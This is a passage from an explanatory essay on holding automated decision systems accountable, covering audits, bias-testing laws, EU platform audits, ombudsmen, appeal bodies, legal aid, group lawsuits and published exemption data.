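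In September 2023, eight months after the study appeared, the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce its postal audits over the credit and change how it selected them. Poor taxpayers had failed to answer those letters for years, but the agency had not made these changes. Some senators had also pressed the agency, so the random audits were not the only cause. Without that evidence, though, the agency could have argued that it was auditing the people who owed most.

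Measurement can miss a fault if the institution decides what counts as an error. The British benefits department checks a random sample of claims every year to estimate how much it overpays and underpays. Those checks would have counted Danielle Johnson's awards as correct, because the software calculated them the way the department thought the law required.

Laws that require testing often leave room to avoid it. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), volunteers searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The law applies only when software substantially replaces a person's judgement, and in practice employers decide whether theirs does. In Europe, the 2026 changes to the AI Act allow more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look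 for bias, but do "not create any obligation" to look, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest platforms as a whole. KPMG compared a recent year's reports and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on the content moderation rules, especially those on handling complaints, a channel that ordinary users depend on. Auditors had also found problems with the tools for reporting illegal content the year before, which suggests that platforms do not quickly fix the problems that audits find. The platforms pay for these audits, though regulators can use the results against them.

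### Ombudsmen, lawyers and lists

An ombudsman can see a pattern in problems that each complainant would attribute to bad luck. But an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, and relies on the agency for information, which allowed Australian officials to mislead the ombudsman about Robodebt.

The newer appeal bodies for social media in Europe have the same weakness. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that handles disputes with six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its cases are starting to show patterns in how platforms misapply their own policies, but in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms can't or won't hand over the content the body needs to judge them. Five such bodies have together handled tens of thousands of disputes, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute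 Settlement*. That is fewer than one for every thousand appeals users made to the platforms themselves.

Lawyers can make an institution hand over its documents, and legal aid has the best record of getting systems changed for people with little money, as in the Idaho and Arkansas cases. It also costs much less than the software. At an assumed $150 an hour, the Idaho lawyers' 2,000 hours would cost $300,000, or $340,000 with their experts, less than 1% of what Michigan paid for MiDAS. Lévesque argues that governments should pay for expertise and legal costs in such cases because the claimants' work benefits the public. Governments would then be funding lawsuits against themselves, and may later cut the money.

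Group lawsuits, including those in Australia and Michigan, have mostly come too late to cause a correction. But they made the errors expensive, and officials planning a scheme like Robodebt can now weigh that cost before they start. European consumer groups have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but most duties for high-risk systems, which would give them grounds to sue, do not apply until December 2027.

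The least tried remedy is to publish data on who escapes automated decisions. Lévesque proposes that organisations report what proportion of people they exempt, who those people are and how they got the exemption, and publish separate error rates for human and automated decisions. With both sets of figures, an outsider could tell whether an exemption was a favour or made little difference. Reporting totals without names would avoid most of the abuse that Meta feared when it refused to mark listed accounts publicly.

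An episode in Congress suggests that publicity can lead lawmakers to vote against their own exemption without leading them to protect everyone else. A 2017 bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act would have let states drop some of that law's protections, such as the list of treatments that insurers must cover. One amendment kept those protections for members of Congress and their staff, apparently for procedural reasons. After journalists pointed this out, the House voted 429 to 0 for a separate bill to remove the exemption. On the same day it narrowly passed the main bill, which still let states drop the protections for everyone else. Neither bill became law.
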